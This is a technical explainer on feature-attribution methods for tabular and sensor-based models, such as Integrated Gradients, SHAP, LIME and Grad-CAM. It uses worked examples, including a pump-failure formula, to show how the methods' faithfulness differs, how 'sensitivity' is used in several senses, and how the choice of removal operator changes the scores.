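# Faithfulness and sensitivity of feature-attribution explanations for tabular and sensor-based models

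## What is a feature attribution, and what would make it faithful?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it contributed to the result. Banks use models to rate loan applicants, hospitals use them to read laboratory results and heart traces, and factories use them to detect failing machines from their vibration. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, and attributions have become a standard way to explain their individual predictions. The scores are routine to compute but much harder to check, because outside artificial test cases nobody has correct scores to compare them with.

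A model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) of d measured values and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower defaults. An attribution is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), in which φᵢ is the score of xᵢ. With most methods, a positive score means that the value raised the output and a negative score means that the value lowered it, but some methods give only non-negative scores.

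Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input x′ against which the method explains the prediction. They use a baseline because blame always involves a comparison. For example, anyone who blames a breakdown on a worn bearing has in mind what would have happened with a sound one. They suggest a black image as the baseline for photographs; for tables, a common choice is the average of the training data. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most where people use the model's numeric output, as when a model sets an insurance premium from a credit record. Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the same total differently among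 the features.

### Rows, recordings and pictures

A row of a table is the easiest kind of input to explain. Its columns have names and usually units: age in years, income in dollars, months since the last missed payment. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit. The notice has to list the principal reasons for the refusal, and a US bank has proposed choosing those reasons by their attribution scores. An applicant who reads that a short credit history counted against them at least knows what the score refers to, and can check whether the recorded length is correct. (Whether the model really relied on it is another matter, and the name of the column does nothing to settle it.)

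Sensor recordings lack such names. An electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, typically has twelve channels, which doctors call leads. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) uses a public collection in which each recording lasts 10 seconds at 500 samples per second, giving 60,000 voltages across the twelve leads. Each voltage is identified only by its time and channel. The voltage 3.214 seconds into lead II means almost nothing by itself; a doctor reads the shape of the curve around it. A list of 60,000 scores would also be unreadable, so software draws them as a heatmap, with colour over the trace.

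Heatmaps came to sensor data from image recognition. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, found that researchers had borrowed almost all the methods for explaining one common type of network on signals from computer vision, and warned that such methods may miss recurring patterns and correlations between channels. On a photograph, the colour lies directly on the object, and a viewer can often tell at a glance whether it marks a sensible region, such as the bird rather than the branch behind it. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) reports that when a signal is marked this way, colour gradients and overlapping lines make the relevant moments hard to pick out, and even experts find some of the patterns that do emerge hard to explain.

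Even a well-drawn heatmap can be hard to interpret if it scores features that don't match what the model uses. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a network so small that they could write down exactly how it works. It classifies pure waves as slow, at about 1 Hz (one cycle per second), or fast, at about 4 Hz. One filter passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other only frequencies above, so whichever filter produces an output identifies the class. A heatmap over time highlights regularly spaced points along the wave, which tells a reader very little because the model relies on frequency, and a single moment has no frequency. When they scored frequencies instead, the map marked the 1 Hz component of the slow wave and the 4 Hz component of the fast one. Both maps explain the same function, and the scores in both add up as completeness requires. The map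 over time can be correct without showing a reader how the model works. With a real model, nobody knows in advance to look at frequency.

Storås and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from eight of the twelve ECG leads, with 74% accuracy on new recordings, and asked two practising physicians to examine heatmaps of this kind laid over the traces. Neither could find a waveform feature that the colour consistently marked. Doctors read each QRS complex (the sharp spike as the heart's main chambers contract) separately, so the physicians had expected the heatmaps to highlight the same part of every heartbeat. The heatmaps mostly did not, and the physicians' confidence in the model fell.

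The panel had only two physicians, neither described as a cardiologist, and the task was unusual because doctors cannot tell sex from an ECG themselves. But that is part of why checking by eye fails, since experts can only compare a heatmap with what they already know. The comparison also takes hours of expensive work, as *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) notes of earlier studies that relied on specialists. The result is also ambiguous. The heatmaps may have misdescribed the model, which Storås and colleagues think most likely, or they may have correctly described a model that had learned to react to noise, which the physicians suspected for the poorer recordings. Separating these possibilities requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on what a doctor expects to see.

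### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on the given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers keep conflating the two. They wrote about models of text, but the complaint applies equally to tabular and sensor-based models. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

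Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation also does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do well because they could tell from the highlights whether to trust the answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

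This removes some of the advantage images seem to have. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that several image methods produce maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline around a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird", but a viewer who approves of it has judged only its plausibility.

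Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Suppose a credit model rejects a sound applicant because a clerk left a digit out of the income. The prediction is wrong, and a faithful attribution gives income a large score against the applicant, which is what someone needs to find the error. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that compare an explanation with evidence that people marked as correct, since those marks record what the model should have relied on rather than what it did rely on.

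People can just as easily mistake what a model relies on for a cause in the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list examples from published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard method supports such a claim without strong further assumptions. For example, a hospital model might predict a higher risk of death for patients on a large dose of some drug only because doctors give large doses to the sickest patients. A faithful attribution would show that the model relies on the dose, but reducing the dose could still kill the patient.

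One causal question about a model is how its output changes when someone feeds in a different number. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that attribution should answer this question, and should therefore set inputs to chosen values rather than only observe which values tend to occur together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, also includes causal links between the real quantities. A genetic marker that affects a prediction mainly through other measurements then receives credit for its indirect effect. It is reasonable to want this, but the scores then depend on assumptions about what causes what in the world as well as on the model, and will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

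Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as something an explanation either has or lacks. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Measuring that degree is hard because the formal definitions of faithfulness conflict.

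### Four uses of "sensitivity"

The vocabulary of testing is no tidier. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas that researchers use to grade explanations and found the same word standing for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. What one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. "Sensitivity" is especially awkward, because some of its uses concern the model and others the explanation, and a high value is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Four uses matter here:

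- The model's response to an input, meaning how much f(x) moves when someone nudges one value. The usual measure is the gradient, the rate of change ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input. It is a property of the model alone, and there is nothing good or bad about a large one.
- The sensitivity axiom, a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues place on attribution methods. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. They add a companion requirement that a feature on which the function does not depend must get zero. Gradients used as scores can break the axiom. Take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2 the output has risen by 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero.
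- Max-sensitivity, which measures the stability of the explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest value of ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ over all inputs y within a small distance r of x, where φ(f, x) is the attribution for model f at input x. Lower means more stable. The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* describes the failure it should catch: a little harmless noise in an ECG, or a slight movement of a lead, can shift the heatmap drastically while the prediction stays the same. But a perfect result is no proof of quality. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes at all has a max-sensitivity of zero and is worthless. And where the model's own behaviour changes quickly from one input to the next, Subhash and colleagues note, a faithful explanation may have to change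 quickly as well.
- The explanation's response to a change in the model. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. Here a large change is the desired result, since the random network has lost everything it had learned. Some widely used methods gave practically the same map both times.

From here on the word never stands alone: it is always the model's gradient, the sensitivity axiom, max-sensitivity or sensitivity to the model's parameters.

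### How much did each reading contribute?

Consider a factory that scores the risk of a pump failing from three readings, vibration v, temperature t and pressure p, with the formula

f(v, t, p) = 2v + vt.

The readings are standardised, so 0 is the average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Today's pump reads (1, 2, 3), and the baseline is an average pump, (0, 0, 0). The model's output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for today's pump and 0 for the baseline, so the scores in an attribution that satisfies completeness must sum to 4.

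The formula does not use p, so any nonzero score for pressure is unfaithful, even if high pressure does wreck pumps in reality. An engineer could still easily believe an explanation that put most of the blame on pressure, because it is the furthest from normal of the three readings.

That leaves vibration and temperature. With vibration at 1 and temperature at its average, the output is 2. With temperature at 2 and vibration at its average, it is 0. With both raised it is 4, so half of the total appears only when the two readings occur together. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using heatmaps as explanations assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, and the term vt violates this assumption. One could say that vibration is responsible for all 4 units, because without it the output falls to 0, and that temperature is responsible for 2, because without it the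 output falls to 2. Both statements are true of the model, but they add up to 6 units when there are only 4 to divide.

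## How do the main methods turn a prediction into feature scores?

For the pump, some common attribution methods give vibration and temperature scores that add up to 6, while others divide the 4 units between the two features. Nearly all common methods rely on one of two computations. Gradient methods use the rate at which the model's output changes with its inputs, so they need a model whose output varies smoothly, such as a neural network. Perturbation methods feed altered inputs to the model and record the outputs, which works for any model.

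### Gradient and input times gradient

The simplest score is the gradient itself:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at the input x.

The pump's formula is f = 2v + vt, so the gradient is 2 + t for vibration, v for temperature and 0 for pressure. At today's readings of (1, 2, 3), the scores are (4, 1, 0). If vibration rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the output rises by 0.4.

These scores describe the effect of small changes to the current input. They need no baseline, but they depend on the units of each feature. If one standard deviation of temperature is 10 degrees, a score of 1 per standard deviation becomes 0.1 per degree, although the prediction is the same.

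Input times gradient removes the units by multiplying each gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

(The original version multiplies by xᵢ alone, which is the same as using a baseline of zero.) The pump's scores become (1 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 0) = (4, 2, 0). The method assumes that the slope stays the same between today's input and the baseline. This is true for a linear model but can be badly wrong for others.

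Input times gradient does not repair the gradient's failure of the sensitivity axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that failure with the function that climbs to 1 and then stays flat:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with input x = 2 and baseline x′ = 0.

For x of 1 or more, the maximum is 0, so f is constant. Its gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though the output has risen from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline still gives a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

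The same thing can happen in practice. Suppose a hospital model treats every heart rate above 150 as equally alarming. For a patient at 170, the gradient for heart rate is zero, even if heart rate is the only reason for the alarm.

### Feature ablation

Feature ablation resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

For the pump, ablation gives overlapping scores of 4 and 2 units, and 0 for pressure. These match the scores from input times gradient because the pump's formula is linear in each reading when the others stay fixed. The two methods differ on the flat function above, where ablation gives the correct score of 1.

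Ablation always satisfies the sensitivity axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, resetting that feature produces the baseline, so its score is the whole difference in output. But ablation can miss features that duplicate each other. For example, suppose an alarm computes a + b − ab from two sensors, both reading 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. The output is 1 and stays at 1 when either sensor alone is reset to 0, so ablation gives both sensors a score of zero. The alarm's scores therefore add up to less than the change in output from the baseline, whereas the pump's add up to more.

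Neighbouring samples in a sensor recording often duplicate each other in this way, so resetting a single voltage may change the prediction very little. Occlusion, the usual version for images and signals, resets a whole patch at a time and slides the patch across the input. The scores depend on the patch size.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to repair the failure on flat stretches. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

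IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

α is the fraction of the path covered. For the pump, the readings at fraction α are (α, 2α, 3α). The gradient for vibration is 2 + 2α, which averages 3 over the path, and vibration rises by 1, so its score is 3. The gradient for temperature is α, which averages ½, and temperature rises by 2, so its score is 1. The scores are (3, 1, 0), which add up to 4.

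Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), if the model is smooth enough. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of the features' contributions. Integrating that rate along the path gives the total change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the flat function, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the score of 1 that completeness requires.

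Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are enough in practice, and recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses 50 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one. For the pump, that gives (3.02, 1.02, 0), which sums to 4.04. A single step gives (4, 2, 0), which sums to 6 and is the same as input times gradient. Checking the sum can therefore show that there are too few steps, but not that the path or baseline is badly chosen.

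Every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, but the division among features can differ. The pump's scores are (2, 2, 0) if vibration rises to today's value before temperature, and (4, 0, 0) if temperature rises first. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 2, 0), a hot pump with average vibration, the straight line gives (4, 0, 0) because temperature does not change along it.

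Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight-line path satisfies a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that do identify the method. One of these sets includes an axiom for how to divide products of powers among the features. With a baseline of zero, vibration gets half of vt and two thirds of v²t. Anyone who thinks v²t should be divided differently can reject that axiom, so the proof doesn't show that everyone must accept these scores.

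### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 rule in game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In attribution, the features are the members and the prediction is the proceeds. The method starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when the method switches that feature, averaged over every possible order of switching.

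If vibration switches before temperature, vibration adds 2 and temperature then adds another 2. If temperature switches first, it adds 0 and vibration then adds 4. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so vibration averages 3 and temperature averages 1. Pressure adds nothing wherever it comes, so the scores are again (3, 1, 0).

The formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i. If f(S) is the output when only the features in a set S have their actual values, then

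φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. For vibration, the four sets are the empty set, {t}, {p} and {t, p}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The changes in output are 2, 4, 2 and 4, and their weighted sum is 3.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named this approach SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no score. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination as before, its score does not fall. The proof takes f(S) as given, so one still has to define the model's output when some features are absent. SHAP usually starts from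 the average prediction over a set of background data instead of the prediction at a single baseline, so its scores add up to f(x) minus that average.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the pump because averaging the scores from the two step-by-step paths, (2, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0), gives the same result as the straight diagonal path between them. The methods can disagree on other functions, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of one that returns the smaller of two numbers. If a production line runs at the speed of its slower machine, this function gives the line's speed. Take machine speeds of 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the slower machine a score of 1 and the faster one 0, because the slower machine's speed is the smaller one all along the straight path. Shapley values give each machine ½, because raising one machine's speed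 has no effect while the other's is still 0. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so that property isn't enough to choose between the methods.

### Which scores are right for the pump?

If the pump's formula were only 2v, all five calculations would give (2, 0, 0), so the interaction term vt causes all of the disagreement. Input times gradient and ablation assign all 2 of its units to each reading, which counts the units twice and produces the sum of 6. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign 1 unit to each reading.

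| Method | Scores (v, t, p) | Sum | Question that the scores answer | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | How fast does the output change per unit of each reading, starting from today's values? | No |
| Input times gradient | (4, 2, 0) | 6 | How far would the output fall if one reading returned to average and today's slope held all the way? | Guaranteed only for linear models |
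| Feature ablation | (4, 2, 0) | 6 | How far does the output fall if one reading returns to average? | Guaranteed only without interactions |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | How much does each reading add as they all move together from average to today's values? | Yes |
| Shapley values | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | How much does each reading add when it changes, averaged over all orders? | Yes |

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features. An engineer who wants to know what the model would predict after only the vibration is repaired should use ablation, which correctly gives a fall of 4. Someone who has to divide responsibility for the whole prediction needs scores that add up to 4. It would be a mistake to read the Shapley value of 3 as the fall to expect from the repair.

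### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every set of features. Three features have only 8 sets, but 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates the scores from a sample of sets:

1. It draws sets of features and writes each as a list z of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that keeps its actual value.
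2. It fills in the remaining features from rows of background data, runs the model on each resulting input, and averages the outputs.
3. It fits g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to those averages by weighted least squares. The fitted φᵢ are the scores.

The weight of a set with |z| of the d features is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ],

where C(d, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full count most. With 12 features, a set of one has about 250 times the weight of a set of six. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. In practice, software can replace infinity with a large constant such as a million, as *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for computing Shapley values, explains.

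For the pump, the six sets between empty and full all have the same weight. The fit returns (3, 1, 0) but differs from the model's output by one unit on four of the six. So g describes the pump's score poorly, even though its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, which the fit is meant to find.

When only a sample of the sets is used, the scores vary from run to run, but they approach the exact values as the sample grows (*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, 2024). Checking the sum doesn't reveal a poor estimate, because the constraint makes even poor estimates add up correctly. Repeating the calculation with another random seed is a more useful check. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest with 12 features using 1,500 sampled sets and 40 background rows, which took about 2.5 seconds per prediction. Patel also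 turned off a default setting that first selects features and can give some of them a score of exactly zero, which a reader could easily take to mean that the model ignores those features.

Gradient methods cannot be applied directly to random forests and other tree ensembles, which are common models for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below $30,000, and returns a fixed number at the end of each branch. Its output is constant between these thresholds and can jump at them, so the gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at the jumps. Integrated Gradients would average those zeros and miss every jump. Ablation, KernelSHAP and LIME still work because they only need the model's outputs.

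TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly. As it passes through each tree, it tracks how much weight the possible sets of features contribute to each branch, so it doesn't have to run the model separately for every set. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to TLD², for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 200 trees, each with 100 leaves and a depth of 8, that is about 1.3 million units of work, however many columns the table has.

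TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but it comes in two versions. When a tree splits on an absent feature, one version follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows took each. The other fills in the feature's value from background rows. The two can give different scores when features are correlated, so readers need to know which version was used.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) also covers Tree Interpreter, a simpler method for trees. It starts from the average outcome in the training data, follows the row down the tree, and credits each change in the average to the feature at that split. The starting average and these changes also add up to the prediction, but the method uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features, while Shapley values average over all orders.

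### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The method creates altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a linear model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

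D is a distance, the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, meaning g should match f near x. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if f is strongly curved even near x.

The pump example shows how much the kernel width can change LIME's scores. Suppose LIME draws artificial pumps from independent bell curves around the average pump, weights them by their distance from today's pump, and fits a line without a penalty. With a large sample, the coefficients equal the model's average gradient over the weighted pumps. A very narrow kernel gives weight only to pumps almost identical to today's, so the scores are the plain gradient, (4, 1, 0). A kernel width of √2 centres the weighted pumps halfway between the average pump and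 today's, and gives (3, 0.5, 0). A very wide kernel weights all pumps equally and gives (2, 0, 0). Temperature then scores zero, even though the output would halve if temperature returned to its average.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses in detail the binning step that the standard LIME software adds for tables. The software divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. It then generates 5,000 artificial rows by choosing a random bin for each feature and drawing a value within that bin. It draws each feature separately, so it ignores any correlation between features. The linear model's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original, and a row's weight depends on how many of its values do.

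Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the readings follow a bell curve, vibrations of 1 and 3 both fall in the top quarter. With temperature at 2, the model's output is 4 for one pump and 12 for the other, but LIME gives both the same scores. Those scores can't add up to both changes in output, so LIME does not satisfy completeness. It does give a score of zero to features the model doesn't use, apart from noise.

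The number of bins can also reduce a feature's score to nearly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, at an input near the middle of each feature's range. Changing from four bins to five brought all the scores close to zero. In effect, LIME compares the feature's average in the input's bin with its averages in the other bins, and with five evenly spaced bins, the middle bin's average equals the average of the other four. Sarpong and Commey list LIME as satisfying the sensitivity axiom, while Sundararajan and colleagues say it does not guarantee this. The five-bin example supports Sundararajan and colleagues, because it shows that a feature that changes the output can get a score of zero.

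There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg found that one score for a model of wine quality changed sign as the width changed, and they suggest large widths to avoid the unstable range. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width when the model is highly non-linear. A wide kernel gives steadier scores, but as with the pump, those scores may no longer describe the model near the input.

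Drawing more samples reduces the noise between runs but doesn't remove the dependence on kernel width. Patel used 5,000 samples for LIME and found its scores 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than those of KernelSHAP. This comparison applies to particular settings and doesn't give both methods the same amount of computation. Patel also turned off LIME's bins, so its scores were slopes per standard deviation, while the KernelSHAP scores were in units of probability. A score of 0.2 for the same feature would therefore mean different things in the two methods.

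Running time may also influence which method people choose. Katakam reports that, on roughly 900 rows with 20 features, input times gradient took 0.01 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 2 seconds. LIME took 15 seconds with 1,000 samples per row, and a version of SHAP for neural networks took 33 seconds.

### Methods carried over from images

Two other methods appear often in work on sensor signals, although researchers developed them mainly for image networks. Both need access to a neural network's internals.

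Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output f(x) and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i sent to unit j.

If a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to f(x), not to the difference between f(x) and the output at a chosen baseline. In practice, people use several variants of the rule, often different ones for different layers. Sarpong and Commey point out that some variants can give a non-zero score to an input that the function does not use.

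Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a set of activation curves that each show how strongly one learned pattern appears over the course of the recording. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each curve and averages that gradient over time to get the curve's weight. It then adds up the weighted curves and sets negative values to zero. Software stretches the result to the length of the recording and draws it as a heatmap.

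The scores do not satisfy completeness, and they cannot show evidence against the predicted class. They are also coarse. If the last layer has 50 positions for a 10-second ECG, each position covers a fifth of a second, which is longer than a normal QRS complex. If the network's first layer combines all the leads, the heatmap has only one value per position, so it cannot show which lead mattered.

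## What does it mean to remove a measured value?

Ablation, Shapley values and LIME all depend on what a model returns when it lacks one of its inputs. Most models return nothing at all in that case. A network trained on three readings needs three numbers, so software has to put something in place of the missing one. (Some tree libraries do accept blanks, but the trees learned how to handle a blank from records in which the value really was missing, which can be informative in itself.)

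The removal operator is the rule for choosing the replacement. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the results as scores. The two versions of TreeSHAP, for example, differ only in how they remove features.

### Five ways to fill the gap

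Suppose a lender wants to know how much age contributed to the score of a 45-year-old applicant who has worked for 25 years. The software could replace the age in several ways:

- Set it to zero. This needs no data, but the model now rates a newborn with 25 years of work behind them.
- Set it to the training mean, say 41.
- Copy the ages of randomly chosen applicants, run the model once for each, and average the outputs. This is the interventional operator, which some papers call marginal.
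- Copy ages only from applicants who match this one on the columns that stay, such as people who have also worked for 25 years. This is the conditional operator, or observational.
- Train a new model without the age column and compare its prediction with the original.

If S is the set of features that keep their values, the interventional and conditional operators define the output f(S) as

interventional: f(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

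conditional: f(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where X is a random record from the data and X_rest is the part of it outside S.

Replacing a feature with its mean can give a different result from averaging the model's output over drawn values of that feature. For example, suppose an alarm returns 1 when a temperature is too high or too low, and 0 otherwise. It returns 0 at the mean temperature, but its average output over real temperatures is above 0. The two approaches agree for linear models.

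### Two sensors that always agree

The choice between interventional and conditional draws matters most when features are correlated. Suppose two sensors on a machine always give the same reading, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model uses only the first sensor: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Today both sensors read 1, so the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.

| Sensors retained | Interventional output | Conditional output |
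|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The operators differ only when the second sensor is retained alone. The interventional operator then draws the first sensor's reading from that sensor's column, where the 1s and −1s cancel out. The conditional operator uses the second sensor's reading of 1, which implies that the first sensor also reads 1.

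The second sensor's Shapley value averages what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. With interventional outputs, that is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. With conditional outputs, it is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. The scores are therefore (1, 0) under the interventional operator and (0.5, 0.5) under the conditional one, and both pairs satisfy completeness.

Retraining the model without the first sensor gives yet another answer. The new model would learn to use the second sensor and predict just as well, so the first would seem worthless even though it is the only sensor the original model uses. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) warn in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* that retraining may fail in this way when features are highly correlated. The warning also applies to ROAR, which tests explanations by deleting the top-scored features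 and retraining.

### Should the second sensor get any credit?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for removing a value with the interventional operator rather than the conditional one. The paper distinguishes the real quantity from the number entered into the model. Even if two real sensors always agree, someone can still enter 1 for one and −1 for the other. In this narrow technical sense, the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the distribution of the others, and the interventional operator averages over that unchanged distribution. KernelSHAP's developers had adopted this operator only as an approximation to the conditional one, but by the paper's argument it is the right quantity to compute.

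The paper supports this with an experiment on 10,299 records of smartphone motion. Each of 1,000 runs used four of the 561 features, chosen at random, and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The paper treated a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct score, and the interventional scores came closer to it. But that formula is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment shows that software can compute interventional values accurately, not that they are the right values to use.

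In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, yet the conditional operator also gave credit to the other seven features. An auditor checking that a model ignores a feature could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

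They also found that conditional scores can depend heavily on the estimation method. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, the only matching row is the patient's own. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, and when every value is unique, all ten features end up with equal scores, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

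The case for conditional values starts from the data. Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional operator is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, say that KernelSHAP can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated, even for a linear model. (By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, which they take as the definition of correct.)

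I find it more useful to look at a case where the choice would change someone's decision.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the average interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

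Both results are accurate. Changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output, but the predictions still carry much the same information about sex, presumably through other columns. An auditor looking for discrimination by proxy would need the conditional score.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22". They object that conditional values depend on which columns are counted as features. If the machine had a third sensor that always agreed with the other two, the conditional scores would drop from ½ to ⅓ each, although the model would still use only the first. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures because one included a redundant column. They also object that interventional values require the model's output on records that could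 not exist.

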